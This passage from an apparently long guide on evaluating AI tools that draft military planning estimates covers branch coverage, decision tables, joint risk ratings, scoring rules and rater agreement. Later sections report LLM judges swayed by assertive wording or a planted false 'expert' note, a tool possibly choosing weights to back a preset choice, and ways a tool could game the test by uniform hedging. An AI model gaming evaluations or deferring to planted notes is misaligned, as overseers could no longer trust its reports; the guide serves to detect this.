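The estimate, M, accounts for branches that a model mentions rarely but not for those it never mentions, so it is best treated as a minimum. A branch with a 5% chance of appearing in any one draft has a 36% chance of being absent from all 20, but less than a 1% chance of being absent from 100. Collecting more drafts does not reveal a branch that the model never mentions. If all 20 drafts list the same eight branches, f₁ and M are both zero, even if every draft omits the weather. Models that share training data may also share these gaps, so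 using several models reduces the problem without removing it.

A better check compares the drafts with other kinds of sources. If the panel and the wargame records produce ten sound branches and the combined drafts contain seven of them, the drafts missed 30% of what people found. For mission analysis, a tester could similarly count the expert points in MA-Bench that every model missed.

### Premortems and red teams

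In a premortem, planners imagine that the plan has failed, and each writes down why. In experiments that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington published in 1989, people gave more reasons for an outcome when they were told it was certain, but whether the outcome was in the past or the future made little difference. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised premortems, has written that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to identify the reasons for it by 30%, a claim that is based on these experiments but overstates their results. More reasons are useful for a reference set, but the experiments did not test whether those reasons were correct.

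Klein and two colleagues reported in 2010 that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and it doesn't show that they found the most likely failures.

A red team is a separate group that attacks the plan, often by playing the enemy. There is little controlled evidence on how many valid branches red teams add. In a 2001 study of group discussion, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that an assigned devil's advocate stimulated less original thinking than someone who really disagreed. A commander may therefore get more from an officer who already dislikes the plan than from one told to argue against it.

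A model can do either job in seconds. The prompt might be, "The evacuation failed. List twelve different causes, starting with those a typical staff would miss." But when Schaeffer and colleagues prompted models to avoid the answer most models would give, the models didn't clearly produce more ideas. A model that criticizes its own draft may just reword the branches it already has.

A tester can check whether the premortem prompt itself helps by comparing it with a second ordinary request for the same number of failures. The panel judges both lists without knowing which prompt produced each one, and counts the sound branches that the first draft lacked. If both lists add about the same number, the benefit comes from asking a second time.

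Staffs may also need a set time to search for missing branches. Chapa and Cantu recommend fixed points at which a team must consider a model's output, including COA comparison and risk assessment. The search would fit well just before COA comparison, while planners can still change the options.

### Branch coverage

Counting branches is a poor way to score a plan, because a draft could list ten unlikely problems and miss the one that matters. Branch coverage weights each branch by probability. It is the share of the plan's total failure probability for which the plan has a branch:

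$$C = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} q_i}{\sum_{i} q_i}$$

Here qᵢ is the probability that failure i is the first to stop the plan, and B is the set of failures for which the plan has a branch. Counting only the first failure prevents double counting when several things go wrong in the same run.

The calculation for the evacuation estimate checks the four conditions in order, using the same invented probabilities that gave the road move a 58% chance of meeting all four.

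| Condition | Chance that all earlier conditions hold | Chance that this one then fails | First-failure probability | Branch in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.050 | None |
| Police | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.190 | None |
| Port | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.076 | Move to the airfield |
| Weather | 0.684 | 0.15 | 0.103 | None |
| **Total** | | | **0.42** | |

The only branch covers the port, so coverage is 0.076/0.42, or 18%. A simple count would give one in four, or 25%. Adding a branch for the police would raise coverage to 64%, compared with only 30% for the bridge.

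The order of the checks affects the result. If the four conditions are independent, the port's share is 24% when the tester checks the port first and 15% when the tester checks it last. The tester should therefore fix the order before reading any drafts and use it for all of them.

Coverage also counts a branch in full even if it might not work. If the evacuees would get out through the airfield in only 40% of port closures, the branch prevents failure in about 3 evacuations in 100. That is 7% of the failure probability, not the 18% that coverage counts. The tester should report both figures, since a draft could otherwise get a high score by adding "if this fails, use another route" to every sentence.

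### Which branches a short plan needs

No plan can list everything. A commander has a few minutes to read an estimate, and a page of remote dangers would hide the serious ones. The reference set might contain 30 entries, and nobody should expect a one-page document to include them all.

Planners can use probability, consequence and time to decide which branches a plan needs. A failure belongs in the main text if it has at least a 5% chance of being the first failure, or at least a 1% chance if many people could die. Shelling of the assembly area would therefore qualify at 1%, while the late arrival of some buses would have to reach 5%. These thresholds are suggestions, and the commander should set the actual values before drafting starts.

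If the force would get less warning than it needs to respond, the response has to be ready in advance, and the document should describe it and name who will carry it out. If there is plenty of warning, the document only needs to give the sign to watch for and the decision that follows. The warning and response times below are invented.

| Failure | First-failure probability | Warning | Time needed to respond | What the text needs |
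|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police leave | 19% | 1 hour | 3 hours | A prepared response |
| Weather stops the move | 10% | 24 hours | 12 hours | A sign and a decision |
| Port closes | 8% | 12 hours | 8 hours | A sign and a decision |
| Bridge is lost | 5% | None | 6 hours | A prepared response |

With these figures, the sample estimate includes a branch for a problem that the staff would have time to handle on the day, and has nothing for the two that need preparation. The missing material would take only a few lines:

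> B Company is on standby to take over the police checkpoints. Engineers are preparing a second crossing in case the bridge is lost. If the port warns of closure, evacuees move to the airfield. If the forecast shows heavy rain, the move starts 12 hours early. There is about a 42% chance that at least one of these problems occurs.

The last sentence gives the total because some readers would otherwise see four fairly small risks and conclude that the overall risk is small. Failures below the thresholds can go in an annex, with one line in the main text giving their combined probability. Thirty entries at 0.5% each could total as much as 15%, which is more than the port and the bridge together.

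## Testing comparison tables and risk ratings

Staffs often condense what they know about each course of action (COA) into a one-word risk rating, such as "low", and a comparison table that ends in a total, such as 15. Neither the rating nor the total is a probability, but both can make a reader surer of a plan than the evidence justifies.

### How a one-point lead reads as a finding

In a weighted decision table, planners weight each criterion by importance, multiply each COA's ratings by those weights, and add up the results. The invented table below compares COA 1, the road move to the port, with COA 2, which waits for an armed escort. Ratings run from 1 to 5, and higher is better.

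| Criterion | Weight | COA 1 rating | COA 1 points | COA 2 rating | COA 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Protection | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Simplicity | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **15** | | **14** |

A draft might report this as "COA 1 scores 15 and COA 2 scores 14. COA 1 is recommended." The arithmetic is correct, and a reader will probably conclude that the staff found that COA 1 is better. But like the other ways of comparing COAs, the table doesn't show how likely COA 1 is to be better or to work.

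COA 1 is one point better on speed, COA 2 is one point better on protection, and they tie on simplicity, so the difference between the totals is the weight for speed minus the weight for protection. If the planners swap those two weights, COA 2 wins by 15 to 14. There are six ways to assign the weights 3, 2 and 1 to the three criteria, and each COA wins under three of them.

The ratings also don't show how large the differences are. COA 1 might be faster by one hour or by twelve, and the table would show 3 against 2 either way. Adding the points makes sense only if every step on every scale is worth the same, which planners seldom check.

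### Whether the recommendation survives

A tester can measure how firm a recommendation is by changing the weights and ratings within plausible limits and counting how often the same COA wins:

$$S = \frac{\text{plausible versions of the table in which the recommended COA wins}}{\text{plausible versions tested}}$$

The result depends heavily on which weights are plausible. If the commander has said that speed matters more than protection, only three of the six assignments fit that priority, and COA 1 wins all three. The commander's priorities are a choice, so the tester shouldn't treat them as a source of error. But if a drafting tool picked the weights itself and the packet doesn't support one order over another, all six are plausible and S is 50%.

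The ratings can be wrong even when the weights are settled. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, there are twelve ways to move a single rating up or down by one point. COA 1 still wins after six of these changes, ties after two and loses after four.

In practice, several ratings may be wrong at once. Suppose each of the six ratings independently has a 50% chance of being right, a 25% chance of being one point too high and a 25% chance of being one point too low. COA 1 then wins 55% of the time, ties 10% and loses 35%. Reporting this result only as "COA 1 is recommended" makes it sound much more certain than it is.

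Some firm recommendations are justified. For example, if COA 1 were rated 3, 3 and 2 and the alternative 2, 2 and 2, COA 1 would score higher under any positive weights.

The tester should set the plausible range before seeing which COA wins. For example, several planners can rate the COAs separately, and the tester can use the spread of their ratings. To find out what readers infer, the tester can show officers the table and ask how likely it is that COA 1 is the better choice. If they answer 80% and S is 55%, they are probably too confident. But S is only a rough substitute for the supported probability, because it reflects only the criteria in the table. If the planners never considered the weather, COA 1 could win every version of the table and still be the wrong choice.

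### Doctrine on decision tables

US Army doctrine covers much of this problem. The 2014 edition of FM 6-0, the Army's manual on command and staff work, warned that a decision matrix may rest on highly subjective judgements and is only part of the basis for a decision. It told planners not to draw conclusions from a quantitative analysis of subjective weights, and suggested that comparing courses of action one criterion at a time was probably more useful than comparing their total scores.

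This is good advice, but it is for the people who build the table. A commander at a decision briefing may see only the totals, and a model that has learned the format could easily reproduce the table without the warning. Two sentences in the draft can avoid the problem: "COA 1 leads by one point because speed outweighs protection. If protection matters more, COA 2 is better." The commander then knows which judgement the recommendation depends on and can make that judgement personally.

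### The joint risk scale

US joint staffs rate risk using the Joint Risk Analysis Methodology, a manual whose current edition, CJCSM 3105.01C, dates from July 2026. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Risk Analysis Methodology* (2023), the previous edition, defines risk as the probability and consequence of an event that harms something valued. It has four levels of each:

- **Probability:** Very Unlikely, Unlikely, Likely, Very Likely
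- **Consequence:** Minor, Modest, Major, Extreme

The assessor picks a level of each and plots the pair on a graph, where curved boundaries separate Low, Moderate, Significant and High risk. Groves, Rich and Scholl (2023), in *Risky Business*, summarise the calculation in the 2021 edition as probability multiplied by consequence, after which the decision-maker's judgement settles the final level. The 2023 edition's text and examples include these combinations:

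| Probability | Consequence | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Very Unlikely | Extreme | Moderate |
| Very Likely | Minor | Moderate |
| Likely | Modest | Moderate |
| Likely | Major | Significant |
| Very Likely | Extreme | High |

The scale deliberately has no level for zero or negligible probability, because removing the last of a risk can take far more resources than it is worth. A "low" rating therefore still means there is some risk.

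Three changes in the 2026 edition affect how a reader should interpret a rating:

| | 2023 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| A Very Unlikely event with an Extreme consequence | Moderate | Low or Moderate |
| "High Trending Up", for a High risk that is getting worse | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Glossary descriptions of Moderate, Significant and High Military Risk | Included | Dropped |

The first change lets writers rate a remote chance of disaster as Low, which the 2023 edition did not allow. The new glossary also drops the descriptions that connected ratings to results, so readers have less help working out what a rating predicts. In the 2023 glossary, High Military Risk meant that mission failure was very likely, and Moderate meant that the force would likely achieve most but not all of its objectives.

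Groves and colleagues, one of whom worked on strategic assessments for the Joint Staff, say that the method is not "a tactical one-size-fits-all approach". Its shortest time horizon is zero to three years, while the sample evacuation takes 36 hours. But a combatant commander's estimate goes up towards the Secretary of Defense, whose staff will know the method's terms and may read "low" as one of them. Army units use their own risk matrix, so a tester should first find out which scale the writer meant.

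### What "Risk is low" commits the writer to

Suppose that "risk" in the sample estimate means the harm from a failed road move, and that a rating never falls when probability or consequence rises. By the 2023 combinations, a writer who calls this risk Low is then making three claims:

- The harm would not be Extreme, however unlikely it is.
- Harm that is Modest or worse is not Likely.
- Nothing harmful is Very Likely, even if the harm is Minor.

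The 2026 edition relaxes only the claim about Extreme harm, which the writer may now call Low if it is Very Unlikely.

Under the invented probabilities used earlier, the road move has a 0.42 chance of failing. That is "Unlikely" on a four-level scale with the common boundaries of 20%, 50% and 80%. Whether the risk can be rated Low then depends on the consequence. Low may be defensible if failure means that the last buses arrive two hours late. But if hundreds of civilians would be stranded on a road under threat, the consequence could be Extreme, and the 2023 edition would rule out Low. The 2026 exception for Very Unlikely events wouldn't apply at 0.42.

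The scale allows a plan that fails two times in five to be rated "low." A commander is unlikely to take "low" to mean a chance of failure that high, but the writer can still cite the manual to defend the rating.

The label for 0.42 also depends on the scale. The *Risk Management Toolkit* from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, includes an older scale for buying equipment. On that scale, 41–60% means "may occur about half of the time" and 11–40% is "unlikely", so lowering the estimate from 0.42 to 0.40 would change the label. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Risk Analysis* (2016), the first edition of the joint manual, used "Improbable" for the level now called "Unlikely", which sounds even further from 0.42.

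Rating each danger separately makes the problem worse. The police have a 19% chance of being the first problem to stop the road move, the weather 10%, the port 8% and the bridge 5%. Each chance is below 20%, so each is "Very Unlikely", and under the 2026 edition a staff could rate each danger Low even if its consequence is Extreme. Yet the chance that one of the four stops the move is 42%. In 2023 the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed assessors to link separate risks and warned that the overall level in a complex system can be higher than the sum or average of its parts. A tester should therefore check whether a draft rates the plan as a whole or only its parts.

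The 2023 edition also has a template for a risk statement, with places for the probability, the harmful event, the period, the source, the consequence, the risk level and the objective at risk. The sample estimate could use it like this:

> The road move has an "Unlikely" probability (about 42%) of failing in the next 36 hours because of the bridge, the police, the port or the weather. Failure would leave hundreds of civilians on a road under threat, an "Extreme" consequence. The risk to the evacuation is therefore at least Moderate.

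The percentage matters because "Unlikely" alone would still leave many readers too confident. The template has no place for the quality of the evidence, although the manual says assessors may weigh their confidence, meaning the strength of their information, the assumptions behind it and the gaps in it. A drafting tool that fills in the template exactly will leave out evidence quality unless prompted to include it.

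A risk assessment can also be clear without using the scale. The 2016 edition reprints part of a letter about options in Syria that General Martin Dempsey, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent to the Senate in 2013. He wrote that the option to control chemical weapons would need hundreds of aircraft and ships and thousands of ground troops, could cost over a billion dollars a month, and would control "some, but not all" of the weapons. The passage gives no probability, but it makes clear that the option would not fully succeed.

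### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid that turns a probability rating and a consequence rating into a risk level. The best-known criticism of such grids is Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which argues that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Cox also showed that decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random when the frequent hazards are mild and the rare ones are severe.

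The joint scale can produce this kind of reversal. In an example in the 2023 edition, five to ten casualties are a Major consequence, and a Likely event with a Major consequence is a Significant risk. Suppose that 200 casualties would be Extreme, and that the evacuation faces two dangers:

| Danger | Probability | Casualties if it happens | Expected casualties | Rating in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
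| Ambush of a patrol | 60% (Likely) | 8 (Major) | 4.8 | Significant |
| Shelling of the assembly area | 15% (Very Unlikely) | 200 (Extreme) | 30 | Moderate |

The shelling has the lower rating but about six times the expected casualties. Under the 2026 edition, its rating could even be Low. A commander who dealt with the highest-rated risk first would protect the patrol and might leave the assembly area exposed.

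Cox also objected that nobody can rate severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain. If shelling might kill nobody or 200 people, the consequence rating depends on whether the assessor uses the average, the worst case or something in between, and the rating doesn't show which.

Defenders of matrices have mostly replied that better design would reduce these faults. In 2012 E. S. Levine recommended logarithmic scales, on which each level covers a range ten times higher than the one below. These scales suit dangers that range from one casualty to thousands, and they make the lines of equal risk straight, so the lines fit a grid better. But two risks in the same cell could still differ by a factor of almost 100, because each of the cell's two ratings covers a tenfold range. In a 2015 paper, Nijs Jan Duijm proposed replacing the grid with a diagram that has continuous scales. The joint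 manual's graph partly does this, and the 2023 edition suggests picturing each risk as an ellipse instead of a precise point.

One could also reasonably reply that expected casualties aren't all that matters. The 2016 edition allows a decision-maker to deal with a probable, moderate threat before an unlikely, extreme one. It also treats most numbers in risk analysis as bounds on a risk rather than measurements of it, so a matrix that ranks some risks imperfectly might be acceptable by its standards.

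These replies are fairly convincing when the commander sees both ratings and can ask about them, but they do little to defend a document that gives only the final risk level. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that calling something high or low without context can cause confusion, and the 2023 edition tells assessors to report the probability and the consequence along with the risk level. "Risk is low" on its own does not meet the manual's standard, whether or not Cox's argument is right.

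### How consistently models fill in the tables

There seem to be no published tests of how consistently current models fill in COA comparison tables or assign joint risk ratings. The closest evidence is about other kinds of judgements, and most of it is old.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, 2023) tested for order effects by asking models which of two similar answers was better, then swapping the answers and asking again. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and the first version of Claude in 24%. These models are long out of date, and the answers were deliberately close in quality. But COAs are often close too, and a table that always lists COA 1 first could bias the comparison towards it.

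In a 2024 study, Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Max Lamparth asked language models for free-text recommendations about military crises, then repeated or reworded the questions and compared the answers. All the models were inconsistent. For most, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could cause more variation than the ordinary randomness between runs. They measured differences in the meaning of the text and did not examine ratings, so the size of the effect on a table is unknown.

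A tester can measure it directly by giving the tool the same packet many times and changing one thing at a time:

1. **Repeat the prompt unchanged.** This shows how much the ratings vary by chance.
2. **Swap the COAs**, so that the escorted move comes first and is called COA 1.
3. **Reorder the criteria.**
4. **Reword a criterion**, for example from "speed" to "time needed to finish the move".
5. **Reverse the scale**, so that 1 is best.

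The tester should track each COA by its content, because its number changes with the order. Suppose the road move wins in 17 of 20 tables when it comes first and in 8 of 20 when it comes second. The difference is 45 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 27, so the order clearly affects the result.

Recording every rating as well as the winning COA is also useful. If COA 1's protection rating ranges from 1 to 4 between runs, the tester can use that spread as a minimum range in the survival test. A spreadsheet should do the arithmetic, so that addition errors aren't mistaken for changes of judgement.

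For risk ratings, the tester should ask for the probability, the consequence and the overall level separately. A tool might rate a risk "low" in all 20 runs but base that rating on "Very Unlikely" and "Major" in some runs and "Unlikely" and "Minor" in others. A commander would prepare differently for each combination.

The tool may also set its weights to favor a COA it has already chosen. To check for this, the tester can ask for the weights in a separate session, using a version of the packet that doesn't describe the COAs, and compare them with the weights in the finished table. If speed gets a weight of 3 only when the packet describes the fast COA, the tool set that weight to support a choice it had already made.

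A rating that never changes may still rest on an incomplete list of dangers, since the models in MA-Bench included fewer than half of the required points on risk.

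## Combining the measurements and checking the score

By this stage a tester has readers' probabilities, a list of dropped hedges, missing assumptions and missing branches, and some doubts about the comparison tables. To decide whether to accept the tool, the tester has to score the probabilities, combine the results, and check that the scores measure what they are meant to.

### Why the score should square the error

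The Brier score for one claim is the squared distance between the reader's probability c and the outcome y, which is 1 if the claim comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the claim's supported probability is p, the expected score is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

The text can't change p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The other term, the squared evidence gap, is zero only when readers' confidence equals p.

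In the evacuation estimate, readers put the chance that the road move succeeds at 0.90, but the evidence supports 0.58. Their expected score is 0.346. Readers of a calibrated text would have an expected score of 0.244, and the difference of 0.102 is the square of the 0.32 gap between the two probabilities. Someone who had read nothing and answered 50% would expect 0.25 on this claim, which is lower, and therefore better, than the score expected for the estimate's readers.

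Scoring by the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, would reward exaggeration. Readers who answered 0.58 would be off by 0.49 on average, readers who answered 0.90 by 0.44, and readers who were certain of success by only 0.42. Band and colleagues call a scoring rule proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The Brier score and the logarithmic score they used as a training reward are both strictly proper.

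A single outcome is very weak evidence about which text is better. The evacuation succeeds 58% of the time, and when it does, the overconfident readers score 0.01 and the calibrated ones 0.18, so the misleading text looks better. The tester needs many outcomes or, with synthetic packets, the expected score calculated from p.

### Three outcomes and the logarithmic score

The logarithmic score, or log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to whatever actually happened. It works with any number of outcomes, which makes it useful for finding out what readers overlooked. The expected excess over a calibrated text is

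$$\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{c_i}$$

Suppose that readers of the evacuation estimate divide their confidence among three outcomes:

| Outcome | Readers | Supported | Contribution to the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The road move succeeds | 0.90 | 0.58 | −0.25 |
| The port closes | 0.06 | 0.08 | +0.02 |
| Anything else stops the move | 0.04 | 0.34 | +0.73 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | 1.00 | **0.50** |

The total is about 0.50 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The success row is negative because readers who give success too high a probability score well when the plan succeeds. Almost all of the penalty comes from the loss of the bridge, the departure of the police and bad weather, which the estimate never lists as outcomes.

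With only two outcomes, success and failure, the excess would be 0.35. The other 0.15 appears because readers also misjudge how the move would fail. They think the port would probably cause any failure, since it is the only problem the text mentions.

The logarithmic score is very sensitive to small probabilities. If readers moved another three percentage points from "anything else" to success, the excess would nearly double, to 0.95, while the Brier score would rise only slightly. A reader who answers 0% for something that then happens gets an infinite loss. The tester should therefore decide beforehand to treat answers below 1% as 1%, so that one careless reader can't determine the result.

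Each measure misses something:

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | Whether readers are too sure or too doubtful | Errors that cancel out |
| Calibration error | Groups of claims with the wrong average confidence | Text that makes every claim sound equally likely |
| Brier score | Errors on single claims, including failure to tell strong claims from weak ones | The direction of the error |
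| Logarithmic score | Outcomes that readers nearly ruled out | Little, but one answer near zero can dominate it |

Results in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) show why calibration error isn't enough. The study tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, on choosing the better of two answers. Two of these models, Jev and Tev1, had almost the same calibration error, at 8 and 9 points. But Jev chose correctly 78% of the time and Tev1 66%, and their Brier scores were 0.17 and 0.21.

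### One total or a profile

There is a good case for giving each tool a single score. A buyer comparing five tools wants one number for each, and a vendor given separate results can usually find some measurement on which its own tool comes first. To calculate a total, the tester also has to state the weights. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had people rate intelligence reports against a set of criteria without telling them how the criteria would be combined. The raters assumed their own weights, which influenced their ratings. A commander who receives four separate results will probably assume weights too.

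The exact weights may not matter much. MA-Bench subtracts weighted wrong moves from weighted required points. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that this score and a plain count of correct items ranked the twenty models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

Models with nearly the same total can have very different faults. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.485 and Kimi K3 scored 0.481, but the judge found an average of 1.4 critical wrong moves per brief for Astra and 2.7 for Kimi. The judge's reliability on wrong moves is poor, but a buyer would still want to know about this difference.

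An invented example shows how an average can hide a fatal fault:

| Part | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 95 | 75 |
| Assumptions | 90 | 75 |
| Branches | 20 | 75 |
| Tables and risk ratings | 95 | 75 |
| **Average** | **75** | **75** |

Tool A writes careful sentences and lists what its plans depend on, but it includes almost no branches. If branches made up half the total, its score would drop to 57 and Tool B's would stay at 75. Anyone who wanted to buy Tool A could argue for equal weights, which sound fair.

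The best solution is to set a minimum score for each part before testing and use the total only to rank the tools that pass. A sound tool may still fail through bad luck. If it has a 5% chance of missing each of four minimums, it has about a 19% chance of missing at least one. When a tool narrowly misses a minimum, the tester can repeat that part of the test with new scenarios.

Readers' confidence in overall success is also a kind of total, and it needs no weights because the readers combine the faults themselves. It is the most important single result, but it can be right by accident. If a draft hedges too much about a sound bridge and leaves out the weather, the two errors may cancel, leaving readers near 0.58 but worried about the wrong thing. Detecting this requires the profile.

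### How many scenarios a test needs

Claims from the same plan are not independent, since one storm can falsify several of them. Drafting errors are also related, because a model that misreads the liaison officer's notes may overstate every claim about the police.

A standard formula estimates how many independent claims a sample is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here n is the total number of claims, m is the number from each scenario, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two claims from the same scenario. The table shows four ways to collect 600 claims, assuming that ρ is 0.3 and that 70% of the claims come true.

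| Scenarios | Claims from each | Worth this many independent claims | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 32 | 16 points |
| 60 | 10 | 162 | 7 points |
| 200 | 3 | 375 | 5 points |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 4 points |

With this correlation, a scenario counts as at most 1/ρ, or about 3.3, independent claims, however many sentences the tester takes from it. Producing more drafts from the same packet adds limited information in the same way. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues graded 30 to 50 briefs per model, but they averaged the briefs within each scenario and calculated the margin of error from the ten averages. This is the right approach, although ten scenarios give wide margins.

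With synthetic packets, the roughly 60 scenarios calculated earlier are enough to estimate the average evidence gap to within 5 points. Checking confidence against real outcomes takes far more scenarios. Even with 200 scenarios of three claims each, divided evenly into four confidence groups, the margin of error in each group is about 9 points.

Small samples also inflate calibration error, which makes good tools look bad. The measure ignores the direction of each difference, so random differences add up instead of cancelling. If readers are perfectly calibrated but each group contains only 25 claims, the calibration error will still be about 7 points. With 100 claims in each group, it will be about 4.

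Comparing two tools takes fewer scenarios than measuring one if both write from the same packets. A hard packet affects both tools, so most of its effect cancels out when they are compared.

### Agreement between raters

People have to judge some parts of the profile, such as whether a draft separates facts from assumptions. US intelligence agencies have a similar task. Their directive ICD 203 requires reports to explain uncertainty, distinguish information from assumptions and consider alternatives. Reports are rated against these standards with an official rubric, on a scale from "poor" to "excellent".

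Marcoci and colleagues tested whether different people apply that rubric the same way. Fifteen raters, who all held or were studying for research degrees in the humanities, trained for two hours and then each rated the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and anything below 0.40 counts as poor.

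| Raters whose scores are averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

They recommend at least three raters. A tester can estimate the number needed from the reliability r of a single rater:

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

The formula gives 0.63 for three raters, close to the measured 0.61. Improving the rubric can help as much as adding raters. When the researchers dropped a vague criterion about visual information, three raters reached 0.76, about the same as six raters with the full rubric.

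The raters were not intelligence analysts, and the researchers could not say whether senior assessors would agree more or less on real reports. Averaging also cancels raters' errors only when they point in different directions. If confident prose impresses every rater, adding raters will make the average score more consistent but won't correct the error they share.

The raters' complaints are at least as useful as the figures. They felt that the rubric rewarded the presence of a feature regardless of its quality, so a report could earn marks for putting facts and assumptions under separate headings even if it sorted them badly. They also said that a report that stated a probability without explaining it got "fair", while one that tried to explain it and made a mistake could score lower. Tuning a drafting tool to such a rubric would therefore train it to leave out its reasons.

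The study does not show whether highly rated reports are more accurate. Ratings for making accurate judgements had almost no relationship with ratings on the other criteria. A reliable rating of a planning draft could likewise be unrelated to whether commanders end up with the right level of confidence, so the tester should check whether drafts with better ratings also have smaller evidence gaps.

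### Texts that differ in one respect

The tester can check what a score measures by writing pairs of texts that differ in only one feature. Each score should change only when the feature it is meant to measure changes.

| Change | Wording score | Assumption score | Branch score | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges only | Should change | Should stay the same | Should stay the same | Should change |
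| One branch deleted | Should stay the same | Should stay the same | Should fall | May go either way |
| Length only | Should stay the same | Should stay the same | Should stay the same | Should stay about the same |

**Hedges.** The tester replaces "carries" with "should carry" and changes nothing else. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) used this method to make hedged, neutral and confident versions of explanations, substituting words such as "might", "likely" and "definitely", then checked that the changes had not affected the length. A model can help to confirm that nothing else has changed, since Liu and Cohan found that their model identified hedges with 97% precision and missed none in 300 hand-labelled samples.

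Deleting a branch such as "If the port closes, evacuees move to the airfield" also shortens the text and removes a hint that the port might close. The tester can keep the length the same by adding a neutral sentence, such as one about where the buses will park. The effect of losing the hint should count in the result, because giving that hint is part of what a branch does.

When a pair of drafts tests whether length affects the score, the sentences added to the longer draft should repeat what the shorter one already contains or supply harmless detail. If they mention a new risk, the pair no longer tests length alone.

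A judge may also change its verdict for no reason. Lukassen and colleagues correct for this by sending the original text twice:

$$E = \text{share of verdicts changed by the edit} - \text{share changed by repetition}$$

If an edit changes 12 of 100 verdicts and repetition alone changes 9, the edit accounts for about 3. A judge counts as biased only if the whole margin of error for E is above 5 points.

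Two other features of their design are worth copying. They added some cues to the better answer as well as the worse one, because a judge that penalizes padding looks accurate when only the worse answer is padded. They also compared notes about the identity of an answer's author with a neutral note saying "software engineer". The identity notes changed no more verdicts than the neutral one, so most of the apparent effect came from adding a note of any kind.

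### How model judges respond to confident style

Confident style should affect the score from a judge that rates wording, but not the score from one that looks for assumptions or branches. If a confident tone earns extra credit for content, the most overconfident drafts will get the best marks.

Older LLM judges could reject correct answers because they were hedged. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty? (2024)* added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing whether they were right, and gave the judges a reference answer. Llama 3 8B accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers in their plain form but only 48% of the hedged versions. The larger Llama 3 70B's acceptance rate fell only from 95% to 92%. Human judges judged answers by whether they were correct.

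More recently, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (*Toward robust LLM-based judges*, 2026) took 351 pairs of answers that people had already compared. They rewrote the better answer in each pair to sound less assertive and the worse one to sound more assertive. The table shows how often a judge that had originally picked the better answer then switched to the worse one.

| Judge | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
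|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6% |
| Kimi K2 | 9% |
| o4-mini | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35% |
| Selene 1 Mini, trained as a judge | 44% |
| Prometheus 7B, trained as a judge | 68% |

The strong general-purpose models did much better than small models trained specifically to judge, so a headquarters should not assume that a specialised judge is safer. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The lower figures may also partly reflect chance, because Zhou and colleagues did not subtract the changes that repetition alone would have caused. Some newer judges also give different verdicts when a comparison is repeated. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Lukassen and colleagues tested in October 2026, did so on about 9% of repeated comparisons of answers to everyday user questions.

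Lukassen and colleagues did not test hedging, but their results suggest that language models used as judges still respond to style. Answer order, which was known to bias earlier judges, had little effect on the five 2026 models they tested. Emotional tone affected these models as much as it had affected judges from 2024, although the emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear.

Letting the judge check the evidence doesn't fully solve the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that inspected a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly. It still marked the work as a failure because a supposed expert had left a false note calling the result wrong. A judge with access to the planning packet might defer to a line such as "reviewed by the chief engineer".

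Using several judges helps less than one might expect. On 216 briefs from MA-Bench, three judges from different companies agreed on 80% to 85% of verdicts and ranked the models in nearly the same order, but they differed in strictness. Qwen3.8-Max scored 0.41 with one judge and 0.49 with another, so the choice of judge would determine whether it passed if the pass mark were 0.45.

Judges can also make the same mistakes. In the study by Lukassen and colleagues, typed decision models and ordinary language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95. The tester should therefore compare any judge's verdicts with those of officers, as well as with those of other judges.

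### How a tool could game the test

The simplest trick is to hedge everything by the same amount. Suppose that the tester writes two versions of a packet. In one, the record supports a 90% chance that the police stay, and in the other 40%. A tool that always writes "The police should keep the route open" might leave readers at 65% both times. The average gap is then exactly zero. The Brier score does detect the problem, with an excess of 0.0625 in each case, and a direct measure of sensitivity shows it even more clearly:

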